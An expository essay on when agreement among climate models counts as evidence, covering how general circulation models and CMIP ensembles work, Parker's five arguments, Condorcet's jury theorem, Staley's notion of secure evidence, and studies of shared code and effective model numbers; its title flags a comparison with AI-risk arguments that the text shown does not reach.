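# Agreement Among Climate Models as Evidence, and Whether Arguments for AI Risk Could Gain Similar Support

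## What are climate models, and what does it mean for them to agree?

A climate model is a computer program that calculates how temperature, wind, rainfall and other conditions on Earth change over decades or centuries. Research centers around the world maintain several dozen of the most detailed kind. These models agree on some questions. For example, they all show the planet warming when carbon dioxide accumulates in the air. Climate scientists often treat such agreement as a reason to believe a result. Philosophers of science dispute when that inference is sound, because modeling groups work from the same physics, check their models against the same observations and borrow one another's code. The same dispute can arise wherever several lines of reasoning lead to one conclusion, as with catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI). People who expect a catastrophe offer many different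 arguments, and how much support those arguments gain from agreeing depends on how much they have in common.

### How a general circulation model works

Researchers can't raise the carbon dioxide on one Earth and compare it with an untouched second Earth, so they experiment on models instead. They let one set of causes vary in the simulation and hold the rest fixed, as the philosopher of science Wendy Parker describes in *Climate Science* (2024). When only natural causes vary, such as the sun's output and volcanic eruptions, the simulations produce far less warming than thermometers have recorded since the late nineteenth century. When researchers add greenhouse gases and aerosols (fine airborne particles, many of which reflect sunlight), the simulated temperatures roughly follow the record.

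Most of this work relies on general circulation models, which solve equations for the motion and energy of the atmosphere and ocean on a three-dimensional grid. The equations express conservation laws: air and water are neither created nor destroyed, and a body of air gains or loses momentum and energy only through exchange with something else. No one can solve these equations exactly for a whole planet, so the program approximates by dividing the atmosphere into boxes roughly 100 km across. For each box, it stores one temperature, one pressure and one wind speed in each of three directions. It uses these values and what flows in from the boxes next to it to calculate how fast conditions in the box are changing. It then moves every value forward by a short step, between minutes and hours long, and repeats the process. With a half-hour step, a simulated century takes about 1.75 million repetitions.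 Linked programs do the same for the ocean, land surface and ice. The output is a long run of simulated weather, and researchers get climate from it as they would from real weather records, by taking averages and ranges over several decades.

Many processes that matter to climate happen inside a single box. A cloud can be far smaller than 100 km, so the grid cannot represent it directly. Modelers instead use a parameterization, a simplified formula that stands in for the process. A cloud formula might take the average humidity and temperature of a box and return the fraction of the box covered by cloud. Physical theory supports some of these formulas well, but Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* that it gives much less help with clouds and turbulence. Different groups choose different formulas.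 Katzav and Parker (2015), in *The future of climate modeling*, trace substantial uncertainty about future climate to uncertainty about how to build parameterizations.

The formulas also contain numbers that measurements don't determine precisely, such as the rate at which cloud droplets turn into rain. Modelers adjust these numbers to make the output fit observations better, which they call tuning. A good fit to the past is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because it is partly a result of tuning. Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton, in *What does it mean when climate models agree?* (2010), also quote a warning from the climate scientists Claudia Tebaldi and Reto Knutti that once modelers are satisfied with a model, they seldom look for other numbers that would match the past equally well but predict a different future.

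Climate scientists call the range of models, from very simple to very detailed, a model hierarchy. Energy balance models are the simplest, and the most basic of them treat the planet as a single point that absorbs sunlight and radiates heat. Models of intermediate complexity include the continents and oceans in coarse form. General circulation models are more detailed, and Earth system models add the carbon cycle and other chemistry and biology to them. An energy balance model runs in moments and is easy to understand, but it can't project rainfall for a region such as Spain.

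### Ensembles, CMIP and the IPCC

Scientists rarely rely on one simulation. They compare a set of simulations, called an ensemble, and what agreement within the set can show depends on how they built it. In a multi-model ensemble, they run different models under the same conditions. The models can differ in their grids, numerical methods, parameterizations and the processes they include. In a perturbed-physics ensemble, they run many versions of one model, each with different values for its uncertain parameters. If all the versions give the same result, that result does not depend on which of those values the modelers chose. It could still depend on the processes and equations that all the versions share. In an initial-condition ensemble, scientists run one unaltered model many times, starting from slightly different weather. The differences that develop between the runs measure internal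 variability, which is how much the climate fluctuates without any outside push, as when El Niño warms the tropical Pacific.

The main source of multi-model ensembles is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which the World Climate Research Programme coordinates. It grew out of a comparison of atmospheric models that began in 1990. Modeling centers run a common set of experiments and deposit the output in a shared archive. Different experiments simulate the recent past, the distant past, the response to an abrupt doubling or quadrupling of carbon dioxide, and the future under possible emissions paths. Katzenberger and colleagues count more than 84 models from at least 43 institutions now available through CMIP.

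That number is less impressive than it sounds, because nobody selected the models to cover the range of plausible ones. CMIP is an ensemble of opportunity, meaning that it contains whatever models exist. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020) explain in *Multi model ensembles in climate science* that any center may apply to put its output in the archive if its model meets CMIP's standards, and that each center submits the model it expects to be most accurate. The result is what they call, quoting Parker, "a collection of best guesses", and best guesses tend to cluster. Some newer groups also run adapted versions of models that older centers wrote. A narrow spread among CMIP results may therefore mean that scientists know the answer well, or only that they made similar choices.

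CMIP results feed into the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body whose volunteer experts have reviewed climate research every five to seven years since 1990. Its current report on the physical science, part of its sixth assessment, dates from 2021, and *Climate Change 2021* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021) summarizes it for policymakers. In early December 2026, governments again put off deciding the timetable for the seventh assessment, according to *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), from the climate news site Carbon Brief. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options that negotiators had discussed in October, all of which placed the next physical-science report in April or May 2028.

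### Forcing, feedback and sensitivity

Most disagreement between models about global warming concerns the size of the planet's response to a given forcing, which is an imposed change in Earth's energy balance. Allan and colleagues estimate that the human contribution to forcing in 2019 was 2.72 watts per square meter relative to 1750, with a 90% range of 1.96 to 3.48. The IPCC's preferred measure, effective radiative forcing, also includes the climate system's quick adjustments to the disturbance, but excludes the response of surface temperature. A feedback is a response to warming that strengthens or weakens it. Melting sea ice strengthens warming because it uncovers dark water, which absorbs more sunlight. Clouds can strengthen or weaken warming, depending on their height, thickness and extent.

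Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is the eventual rise in global mean surface temperature after carbon dioxide doubles, and it depends on both forcing and feedback. Suppose, in round figures, that a doubling imposes a forcing of 4 watts per square meter and that, once all feedbacks have acted, the planet sheds an extra 1.3 watts per square meter to space for each degree of warming. The planet then regains its energy balance after warming by 4 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.1°C. If clouds amplify the warming somewhat more, so that the planet sheds only 1.0 watt per square meter per degree, ECS rises to 4°C. A modest difference in how two models treat clouds can therefore change ECS by nearly a degree.

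Climate models produce projections, which are calculations of what would happen if emissions followed a specified path. A projection differs from a forecast because it includes no judgment about which path the world will take. The IPCC's 2021 report uses five such paths, from very low to very high emissions, and does not assess how likely any of them is. When models agree about the year 2100, they agree about what would happen under a given path.

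### What counts as agreement

Two models never produce identical numbers, so they can only agree about something less exact than their full output. Parker defines agreement in terms of a hypothesis H about the real climate. A simulation indicates that H is true if its output, read as a set of statements about the real climate, entails H. An ensemble agrees on H when every simulation in it indicates that H is true. In Parker's example, H is the hypothesis that temperature will increase by between 1 and 1.5°C. If all the simulations give increases between 1.2 and 1.4°C, they agree that H is true, even if no two give the same figure.

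Agreement is therefore always relative to a hypothesis. The ensemble in the example splits on whether the increase will exceed 1.3°C, but even an ensemble with results ranging from 0.2 to 6°C would agree unanimously that there will be some warming. Hearing that "the models agree" doesn't tell us much unless we know how much the hypothesis rules out.

Working scientists accept less than unanimity. For its maps of future change, the IPCC's sixth assessment reported a robust signal at a location only if at least 80% of the models agreed on the direction of the change and at least 66% showed a change large enough to stand out from internal variability. These thresholds are conventions. Parker notes that the IPCC claims no particular evidential significance for results that pass them, though readers often treat such results as likely to be correct. Philosophers also relax the strict definition.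 *Robustness of climate models*, in *Philosophy of Science*, quotes Parker's description of cases in which "all (or nearly all)" members of an ensemble agree, such as two dozen models that all put the 2090s more than 2°C above the 1890s.

Authors use the word "robustness" in more than one way. In its most useful sense, it means agreement on a result across models, methods or arguments that differ in their assumptions. This definition leaves open whether they differ enough for the agreement to count as evidence. Parker treats robustness and agreement as synonyms. Pirtle and colleagues use the word only when the models are independent of one another. They take that requirement from the biologist Richard Levins, who introduced the idea of robustness into the study of models in 1966.

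### Three kinds of climate claim

Whether agreement among models counts as evidence may depend on what they agree about, and scientists hold some climate claims much more firmly than others. The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high, based on the evidence and how far it agrees. Where it can, it also states a probability in fixed terms: "likely" means at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%.

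The core climate claims are the firmest: greenhouse gases warm the climate, people caused most recent warming, and more emissions bring more warming. Allan and colleagues call it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land, and attach no probability. The IPCC's previous assessment, in 2013, had called it "extremely likely" (at least 95%) that human influence was the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century. Carbon Brief's *How the AR6 WG1 summary for policymakers compares to its predecessor* quotes an IPCC author, Ed Hawkins, who described the new wording as a statement of fact. The best estimate of human-caused warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019 is 1.07°C, close to the observed warming of 1.06°C. The 2021 report's very likely range for warming by the end of this century is 1.0 to 1.8°C on the lowest emissions path and 3.3 to 5.7°C on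 the highest, and these ranges do not overlap.

The most important global quantity is ECS. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, in which it has high confidence. Its very likely range is 2 to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower limit but only medium confidence in the upper. There is little doubt, then, that doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet, but the amount remains uncertain by a factor of about two. The models in CMIP's sixth phase produced a wider spread of sensitivities than the range the IPCC settled on, and a higher average than its best estimate. The IPCC reached its figures by combining several lines of evidence, each with its own data and methods, such as past climates and thermometer records.

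Regional detail covers what happens to rainfall, storms, drought and heat in particular places. The current IPCC report expresses low confidence in how the North Atlantic storm tracks, the usual paths of weather systems across that ocean, will change. Low confidence means that the evidence doesn't let scientists say much either way, not that change is improbable. The IPCC does, however, have medium confidence that storms in the North Pacific will continue to shift toward the pole, and high confidence that monsoon rain will increase over South and Southeast Asia in the middle to later part of this century. But models still differ from observations in regional rainfall, among other respects, and regional results depend heavily on winds and ocean currents, which scientists find harder to project than global temperature.

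### When evidence confirms a hypothesis

To ask whether agreement supports any of these claims is to ask about confirmation. Evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability; it need not make the hypothesis probable. Write H for the hypothesis and e for the evidence, here the fact that the models agree on H. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of H in light of e:

P(H | e) = P(H) × P(e | H) ÷ P(e)

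The evidence therefore raises the probability of H exactly when P(e | H) is greater than P(e). P(e) is a weighted average of the probability of e if H is true and the probability of e if H is false, so it is smaller than P(e | H) only when e is more probable if H is true than if H is false. The likelihood ratio, P(e | H) divided by P(e | not-H), compares these two probabilities directly. Evidence confirms H when the ratio is greater than 1, and multiplying the earlier odds by the ratio gives the new odds, so the ratio also measures the strength of the confirmation.

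Suppose the models would agree with probability 0.9 if H were true and 0.3 if H were false, which makes the likelihood ratio 3. If the models agree, odds of 1 to 4 for H (a probability of 20%) become odds of 3 to 4 (about 43%).

In that example, agreement more than doubles the probability of H, but H is still more likely to be false than true. The size of the increase depends on the 0.3 probability that the models would agree if H were false. If several models share an error that would lead them to agree on H whether or not it was true, that probability might also be 0.9. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and agreement would not be evidence for H, however many models took part.

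Climate scientists had relied on agreement for years with little discussion of that second number. In what they call a rough survey of articles published since 1990 in six leading climate journals, Pirtle and colleagues found 118 whose authors relied on agreement between models to inspire confidence in a result. The paper does not give the total number of articles in those journals, so the survey shows that this reasoning was common but not what share of climate research used it. One study they cite, by Richard Seager and colleagues in 2007, reported that 18 of 19 models agreed on a drier southwestern United States over the coming century. The IPCC's fourth assessment, also from 2007, listed the models' unanimous projection of substantial warming as one of several reasons to believe it. Pirtle and colleagues found no account in this literature of how, and how much, models must differ before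 their agreement counts in favor of what they agree on.

Philosophers have since given conflicting answers. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Parker found no argument that would justify significantly greater confidence in a hypothesis about future climate that scientists consider not yet settled when today's models agree on it. The usual explanation is that the models are not independent enough, but Corey Dethier thinks this explanation is wrong.

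## Does agreement among climate models make a prediction more likely to be true?

In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker set out five arguments for why agreement among models on a hypothesis H might give us reason to believe H, and checked whether today's climate models satisfy their premises. One argument concludes that H is probably true. Three conclude only that scientists should be more confident in H. The fifth concludes that their evidence for H has become more secure, meaning less likely to fail if an assumption behind it proves wrong. Parker found that each argument, applied to climate models, depends on a premise that nobody has managed to support. Even Dethier calls this the apparent consensus about predictions of future climate.

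### The argument that the prediction is probably true

The most ambitious argument has two premises:

1. It is likely that at least one simulation in the ensemble is correct about H.
2. Every simulation in the ensemble indicates that H is true.

If both premises hold, H is likely to be true. Nobody has to know which simulation is correct, because they all give the same answer. The models don't have to be independent of one another either. Premise 2 is easy to check, so whether the argument succeeds depends on premise 1, and Parker considers two ways to defend it.

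One argument for relying on agreement appeals to how scientists put the ensemble together. If its models covered every plausible way of representing the climate, at least one would probably be accurate, so a prediction they all shared would probably be true. Neither a perturbed-physics ensemble, which uses a single set of equations, nor an ensemble of opportunity such as CMIP covers that range. Even an ensemble that covered everything scientists now consider plausible might leave out a process that no one has thought of.

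*On the meaning of independence in climate science* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2017) shows how easily premise 1 would follow if the models' errors were independent. If eight models are each as likely to overestimate ECS as to underestimate it, and one model's error is no guide to another's, the chance that all eight err in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. ECS would then almost certainly lie between the lowest and highest estimates, so at least one model would be correct about any hypothesis of the form "ECS is above 2°C". In the generation of CMIP models discussed in the paper, the estimates ran from 2.1 to 4.4°C. With eight independent models, scientists could have been 99% sure that ECS lay in that range. Annan and Hargreaves find this much confidence unrealistic, because all climate models share some limitations.

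The other defense of premise 1 appeals to past performance. If the ensemble has usually contained a correct simulation for hypotheses like H, it probably contains one now. Tuning weakens this inference, as it weakens any inference from a good fit to the past. The record also depends partly on models. Measurements have large gaps, so scientists often compare climate models with a reanalysis, a dataset they produce by feeding the measurements into a weather or climate model that fills the gaps. If that model and the climate models under test share an error, the comparison won't reveal it. Reanalyses do contain errors. Katzenberger and colleagues cite a case in which odd El Niño predictions led researchers to a previously unknown flaw in the reanalysis behind them.

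Projections from old models can be tested without the problem of tuning, because no one can tune a model to measurements that don't exist yet. Several years after Parker's paper, Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming that older models projected with the warming that followed their publication. As the climate science blog RealClimate (2019) explains, they also compared warming per unit of forcing, because some old projections assumed that carbon dioxide would reach 450 parts per million by 2020. It did not, so those projections would have missed the observed warming even with perfect physics. Comparing projections with later measurements is a much better test than a fit to the past. But this comparison concerns global temperature over a few decades, so even a good result gives little support to premise 1 when H is about rainfall in one region in the 2090s.

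An ensemble's overall record can also overstate how reliable its unanimous results are. Suppose researchers check 100 past hypotheses and find that the ensemble contained a correct simulation for 90 of them. If the simulations disagreed about 80 of the 100, those 80 count as successes automatically, because when simulations give opposite answers one of them has to be right. The simulations were unanimous on the other 20 and right about only 10 of them, so their unanimous results were no better than a coin toss despite the ensemble's 90% record. Premise 1 requires a record for unanimous results alone, and scientists have few such cases to count for changes over many decades.

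### The Bayesian argument

Scientists might reasonably settle for evidence that raises their confidence in a prediction without showing that it is likely to be true. The premise of Parker's Bayesian argument is that climate models are much more likely to agree on a prediction if it is true than if it is false. The conclusion is that agreement should make scientists significantly more confident in the prediction.

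Parker sees no good reason to accept that premise. All the models leave out some processes and simplify others, and limits on computing power lead every group to make similar compromises. Katzenberger and colleagues warn that a bias can persist even in the ensemble mean when most models share components, parameterizations or tuning strategies. Pirtle and colleagues reported in 2010 that model builders had not evaluated whether general circulation models are independent.

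Even if each model is right more often than it is wrong, their agreement may not support a prediction, because its strength as evidence also depends on when their mistakes coincide. An extreme example shows why, though no one thinks that climate models behave this way. Suppose three models are each correct about H with probability 0.6, whether H is true or false. When H is false, they always err together, so all three wrongly indicate H with probability 0.4. When H is true, their mistakes rarely coincide, so at least one model is usually wrong and all three are right with probability only 0.1. Agreement on H is then four times as probable if H is false as if it is true, and scientists who see it should become less confident in H.

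Annan and Hargreaves fairly object that Parker takes the dependence between models from the climate literature without defining it in a way that would let anyone measure it. But Parker argues that people who rely on agreement need to show that mistaken agreement is improbable, and the lack of a measure makes that harder to show. Without a measure, Parker's argument also doesn't establish how little agreement is worth, so agreement might still justify a modest increase in confidence.

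### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet proved a result that seems to apply to agreement among climate models. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, independently of the others. Condorcet's jury theorem states that the probability of a correct majority then increases with the size of the group (for odd numbers of voters, which rule out ties) and approaches 1.

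If 11 voters are each right with probability 0.6, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability about 0.75. With 101 voters, the probability is about 0.98. But if ten of the 11 copy the eleventh, the majority is right exactly when that one voter is right, so the probability stays at 0.6.

In the climate case, each model is a voter on whether H is true. Under the theorem's assumptions, agreement among all the models would be very strong evidence, stronger than a majority. If each model is right with probability 0.6, whether H is true or false, then 11 independent models all indicate H with probability 0.6¹¹ if H is true and 0.4¹¹ if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.5¹¹, or about 86, which would raise the probability of H from 20% to about 96%. If the models are copies of one another, the ratio is only 1.5, and the probability rises from 20% to about 27%.

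Parker again objects that nobody has shown the models to be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence each other may still not be independent, because the same things can influence all of them and lead to correlated mistakes. For example, jurors who never speak to each other may all have heard the same lying witness. Similarly, two modeling groups that have never shared code may both rely on the same incomplete theory of clouds.

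Even a small chance of a shared flaw can greatly weaken agreement as evidence. If the 11 models in the earlier example have a 5% chance of sharing a flaw that makes them all indicate H whether or not it is true, and are otherwise independent, the likelihood ratio falls from 86 to about 1.07. Without the flaw, 11 models that are each right only 60% of the time would almost never all agree, so when they do, the flaw is by far the most likely explanation. More accurate models would raise the ratio, but no number of models, however accurate, could raise it above 20 (1 ÷ 0.05), because the flaw gives them at least a 5% chance of agreeing on H when H is false.

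Mathematicians have looked for versions of the theorem that tolerate some dependence between voters. *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, describes one with an opinion leader, whom each other voter follows with some fixed probability. A very large group is still almost certain to be right if that probability is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is each voter's own chance of being right. For p = 0.6, the limit is one sixth. If each voter follows the leader more often than that, a very large group is right only when the leader is, which happens 60% of the time. A widely copied climate model could have a similar effect.

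Dietrich and Spiekermann also find that restoring independence undermines the theorem's other assumption, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Statisticians can restore independence by considering only cases in which everything that influences all the voters is the same. But in some of those cases the common evidence is misleading, and each voter is more likely to be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assume only that voters tend to be competent, meaning that easy questions are more common than correspondingly hard ones. Under this assumption, larger groups still do better, but they no longer approach certainty. Suppose that four questions in five are easy and each voter gets them right with probability 0.7, while on the fifth something misleads everyone and the probability is 0.3. The majority in a very large group is right about almost all the easy questions and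 wrong about almost all the hard ones, so its reliability levels off at 80%.

This weaker theorem would still justify some extra confidence in what climate models agree on, but only if scientists had grounds for thinking that the models are usually competent on questions like H. For unsettled questions about the distant future, scientists would have to infer that competence from the models' performance on other questions. If H is narrow, such as the hypothesis that ECS is between 3.0 and 3.1°C, even a good model will probably miss that interval when H is true, so it will not be right more often than wrong in the way that Condorcet's theorem requires.

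### Models as a random sample

Parker's sampling argument treats the models in an ensemble as a random sample from the much larger set of all models that would meet some standard of quality. Pollsters reason similarly when they learn about millions of voters by asking a thousand chosen at random. If 20 models drawn at random all indicate hypothesis H, we can be 95% confident that at least 86% of the larger set would too. A further premise is that H is more likely to be true if the great majority of good models indicate it.

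Parker rejects the claim that the sample is random. Each center develops its model from earlier ones, within the limits of its computers and the interests of its staff, and much of the larger set of possible models remains unexplored. Scientists may have tried only the designs that were easy to develop from existing models, and those designs may agree with one another more than good models in general would. Jebeile and Crucifix likewise conclude that a set of best guesses can't substitute for a representative sample of possible climates. Nobody can list the possible models or say how to count them, so it is also unclear how to define the larger set or what it would mean for 86% of it to indicate H.

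Some statistical work on ensembles has relied on an even stronger assumption, that the models' results scatter independently around the true value. Annan and Hargreaves show that, under this assumption, the 19 CMIP models with sensitivities listed in the IPCC's 2007 report would give an ECS of 3.2°C, with a 95% confidence interval of only ±0.3°C. The interval would shrink with the square root of the number of models, so scientists could halve the uncertainty by quadrupling the number of models, without learning anything new about clouds. In 2021, the IPCC's likely range was still more than twice as wide, even though it drew on far more evidence of other kinds and had a lower confidence level.

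Comparisons with observations also count against the assumption. The average of an ensemble usually matches observations better than most of its members do, because some errors cancel. But Annan and Hargreaves report that the average does not converge on reality as the ensemble grows. A bias remains, as we would expect if the models share some errors.

### Security

Parker's last argument comes from the philosopher of science Kent Staley and has a different aim. Staley (2004), in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, distinguishes the strength of evidence from the security of the claim to have that evidence. Any such claim depends on assumptions, such as that an instrument works properly. Strength is how well the evidence supports H if the assumptions hold, and security is how well the claim survives if one of them fails. Staley compares the scientist to an engineer with material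 left over after designing the pilings of a bridge. The engineer can use it to reinforce those pilings or to build extra ones. Similarly, a scientist can use a second test to check the assumptions of the first or to reach the same conclusion by a separate route.

Staley's main example is the discovery of the top quark, a particle that theory had predicted. In 1994 a team at Fermilab reported on three searches for different signs of its decay. They found 2, 7 and 6 candidate events, where other processes alone would have produced about 0.6, 3.1 and 2.3. The probability of such an excess arising by chance was 0.12, 0.041 and 0.032 for the separate searches, and 0.0026 for all three combined. If an assumption peculiar to one search had been false, the team would have had to give up the figure of 0.0026 but would still have had some evidence from the other two. Combining the searches therefore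 made it safer to claim that there was some evidence for the top quark, but did not make the figure of 0.0026 any safer, because that figure depended on the assumptions of all three searches being true.

Parker adapts the idea to climate models. Suppose one model indicates H, and this counts as evidence provided its cloud formula is good enough. A second model with a different cloud formula also indicates H. If the first formula is badly wrong, scientists still have the second result. The two models can have much in common and still provide this protection, but only against the failure of assumptions they don't share. Staley (2011), in *Using Inferential Robustness to Establish the Security of an Evidence Claim*, later defined a secure claim as one that remains true in every scenario the scientists can't rule out. By that standard, agreement between models that share a doubtful assumption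 is at most partly secure.

Parker thinks the argument fails for climate models at an earlier point. A second result helps only if it is itself evidence for H, and for unsettled hypotheses about long-term climate change, Parker thinks scientists largely don't know whether a single model's result is evidence at all. This doesn't mean the results count against H, but scientists can't claim a second result as backup until they have shown that it would still support H if the first one failed.

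The top-quark team also checked how often its methods agreed by mistake. One of the searches used a computer procedure to pick out events containing a bottom quark, which a top quark nearly always leaves behind. The team ran two other procedures on the same data, and five of the original six events were also picked out by at least one of them. That agreement was impressive only because the team had also tried the procedures on control data. When the first procedure made a mistake there, at least one of the others repeated it only about 20% of the time, so if all six events had been mistakes, the team would have expected about one match. Staley uses the term discriminant validation for checking that methods do not agree when the thing researchers are looking for is absent. Climate scientists have no set of control planets on which H is known to be false, so they cannot directly count how often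 their models agree by mistake.

### Which predictions Parker's conclusion covers

Parker's conclusion applies to what *When Climate Models Agree* calls interesting hypotheses, which scientists don't already consider very likely to be true or very likely to be false, and which they regard as a priority for further study. In climate science, these are mostly numerical claims about global or regional change over several decades to centuries. They don't include core claims, such as the expectation that warming will continue. In a footnote, Parker says this expectation rests on basic physics, theoretical analysis, observations and simpler models as well as on agreement among complex models. Scientists can therefore be sure that the planet will keep warming without first deciding how much the agreement adds. Parker also warns against using uncertainty about the details as a reason to delay climate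 policy.

Precise values of ECS and most regional projections fall inside the group. Which predictions belong to it changes as evidence accumulates. For example, whether ECS exceeds 2°C was still an open question in 2011, but the IPCC's combined evidence has since largely settled it.

Parker also leaves open the possibility that agreement matters, concluding only that none of the five arguments justifies a *significant* increase in confidence. A small increase might still be justified, and someone might find a better argument or show that the existing ones require less than Parker supposed. Dethier does the latter, arguing that models can support a claim by agreeing even if they are not independent.

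### What would satisfy the conditions

Weather forecasters come much closer than climate scientists to meeting Parker's conditions. Their ensembles also contain related models with common flaws, but forecasters find out within days whether it rained. After a few years, they can count how often it rained and how often it stayed dry when every model indicated rain. They can calculate the likelihood ratio directly from those counts, without a theory of independence. The same check on a projection for the 2090s would take most of a century.

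Climate scientists could still strengthen the argument from agreement. They could build ensembles deliberately to cover the plausible ways of representing clouds and other uncertain processes, which would help support the claim that at least one model is right. They could reserve some observations for testing and not use them for tuning, preferably direct measurements rather than reanalyses. They can already use random sampling on a small scale, by drawing the uncertain values in a perturbed-physics ensemble at random from a stated range. Agreement is then evidence about all the versions of that model within the range, but not about models with different equations. To make an evidence claim more secure, they would have to show that each model's result is evidence on its own and identify the assumptions on which the models differ. To use the Bayesian argument, they would have to estimate how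 likely the models are to agree on H by mistake, which depends on how much the models have in common.

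## How much do climate models share, and what does sharing do to their agreement?

Climate models share a great deal, which researchers have measured mainly by tracing computer code from one model to the next and by looking for models whose output is unusually alike. Both methods show that CMIP contains many more models than independent attempts to simulate the climate. How this affects the models' agreement is harder to work out, because two models can share code and still disagree, or share no code and make the same mistake.

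### Tracing the code

Because modeling centers build new models from old ones, researchers can trace a model's ancestry. Kuma (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, used the published literature to reconstruct the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which took part in CMIP, and identified 12 main families. The study concentrates on the atmospheric part of each model because, according to Stanley (2023) in *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models*, scientists think that atmospheric physics, especially the treatment of clouds, contributes most to uncertainty about climate sensitivity.

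The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), a Canadian climate service, counts 14 families rather than 12 in its summary of the same research. The families differ greatly in size, with the three largest making up about 70% of the models in CMIP's sixth phase (CMIP6), up from 52% in the fifth (CMIP5).

Related models often behave alike. The six CMIP6 models descended from the atmosphere model of Britain's Hadley Centre have very similar cloud feedbacks and above-average climate sensitivity. A family of five descended from a model from the University of California, Los Angeles, has below-average sensitivity. But the two largest families, with 17 and 14 members, spread widely around the average of the whole ensemble. The Consortium attributes this spread to tuning, in which each center adjusts a borrowed component until it works well with the rest of its own model. These adjustments can change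 the component's behavior substantially.

Common ancestry also doesn't predict agreement on every question. *Assessment of Abrupt Shifts in CMIP6 Models using Edge Detection* (Terpstra et al., 2024) counted how many parts of the climate system, such as Arctic winter sea ice, shifted abruptly in each model as carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year. It found no significant difference between Kuma's families (p = 0.475). This is weak evidence that ancestry doesn't matter here, because some of the families had as few as three members, and a test on such small groups can easily miss a real difference.

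### Comparing the output

In *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread (ClimSIPS v1.0.1)*, Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2023) looked for model families by starting from the models' output rather than their code. For each simulation, they made two world maps of averages over 1905 to 2005, one of surface air temperature and one of air pressure at sea level. They removed areas where all models look much the same and areas where internal variability is largest, and used what remained as a fingerprint of the model. The distance between two simulations is the typical difference between their maps, scaled so that temperature and pressure count equally.

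They used absolute temperatures, not changes over time, because modelers have seldom prioritized tuning models to absolute values. If every center had tuned its model to the same temperature map, unrelated models would have looked related.

Repeated runs of one model were typically about 0.05 apart on this scale, while models with a known connection were often 0.1 to 0.6 apart. Merrifield and colleagues called a group of models a family if its members were all closer to one another than to any outsider and their median distance was below 0.56. They acknowledge that this cutoff is subjective, so they checked the results against the models' documentation. By this standard, the 37 differently named models in CMIP6 formed only 19 separate groups, while 29 models in the older CMIP5 formed 20.

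Shared code can explain most of the families. Five models in one family, including a Korean and an Australian one, use the same version of the Hadley Centre's atmosphere model. Another Australian model, which uses an older version, fell outside the family. Code is a less obvious explanation for the family formed by models from two French groups, because their atmosphere models have no common origin that would account for it. Merrifield and colleagues suggest that the groups' efforts to collaborate, or their similar ocean components, may be responsible.

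### The effective number of models

An older approach ignores model families and estimates how many independent models would contain as much information as the whole ensemble. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, applied this to 24 models from CMIP's third phase. They mapped each model's errors in 35 quantities, such as rainfall and cloud cover, by comparing its average climate for 1979 to 1999 with observations. The effective number of models would be one if all 24 had identical error maps, and 24 if the maps were entirely uncorrelated.

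One of their two methods uses the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between the models' error maps. Eigenvalues are numbers that show how far the variation in such a table is concentrated in a few common patterns. The effective number is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. When every pair of models has the same correlation r, this simplifies to

effective number = M ÷ (1 + (M − 1) × r²)

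where M is the actual number of models. With 24 models and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the effective number is 24 ÷ 6.75, or about 3.6.

The real correlations vary from pair to pair, and Pennell and Reichler's estimate depended on how they treated the ensemble's average error map. When they left it in, the method gave an effective number of three to four. When they first removed the part of each model's map that matched the average, it gave 7.5, and their second method gave about 9. The pairs whose errors were still clearly correlated after this step were models from the same center or with common code. Adding a twenty-fifth model of the same kind would have increased the information by 1 to 1.5%, compared with about 4% if the models had been independent.

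The larger estimates, of eight or nine effective models, describe how much the models differ from one another. They don't mean that scientists have eight or nine independent estimates of the truth, because the method removes the models' average error. Removing it is a sensible way to find out which models are closely related, but it discards the mistakes that all the models share, which are the ones most likely to make them agree on something false. Annan and Hargreaves, who made their calculation about eight independent models in response to a published figure of eight from this line of work, doubt that the method has a clear theoretical basis.

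### Code, ideas, data and error

Of the things climate models share, only errors directly weaken their agreement as evidence. Shared code, ideas and data matter because they can produce the same errors in different models.

Katzenberger and colleagues list three American models, a Canadian one, a British one and a Norwegian one that use McICA, a method for calculating how radiation passes through a cloudy atmosphere. If the method has a flaw that affects some prediction, all six models may get that prediction wrong. But if it is accurate enough for the question, sharing it does no harm and probably makes each model more reliable. The same is true of conservation of energy, which every center builds into its model, and nobody would want centers to vary it for the sake of independence.

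Modeling groups that share no code can still rely on the same incomplete theory. Comparing their code would not reveal this. Comparing their output would not reveal it either if every model left out the same process, because the omission would not make any model stand out.

Tuning models to the same observations can have a similar effect. The models will tend to match those observations, and one another, whether or not they represent the underlying processes correctly. Katzenberger and colleagues describe CMIP6 models in which errors in the amount of cloud partly offset errors in the amount of liquid water in the clouds, making the clouds' overall effect on radiation look more accurate than it should. Such errors may not offset each other in the same way in a warmer climate.

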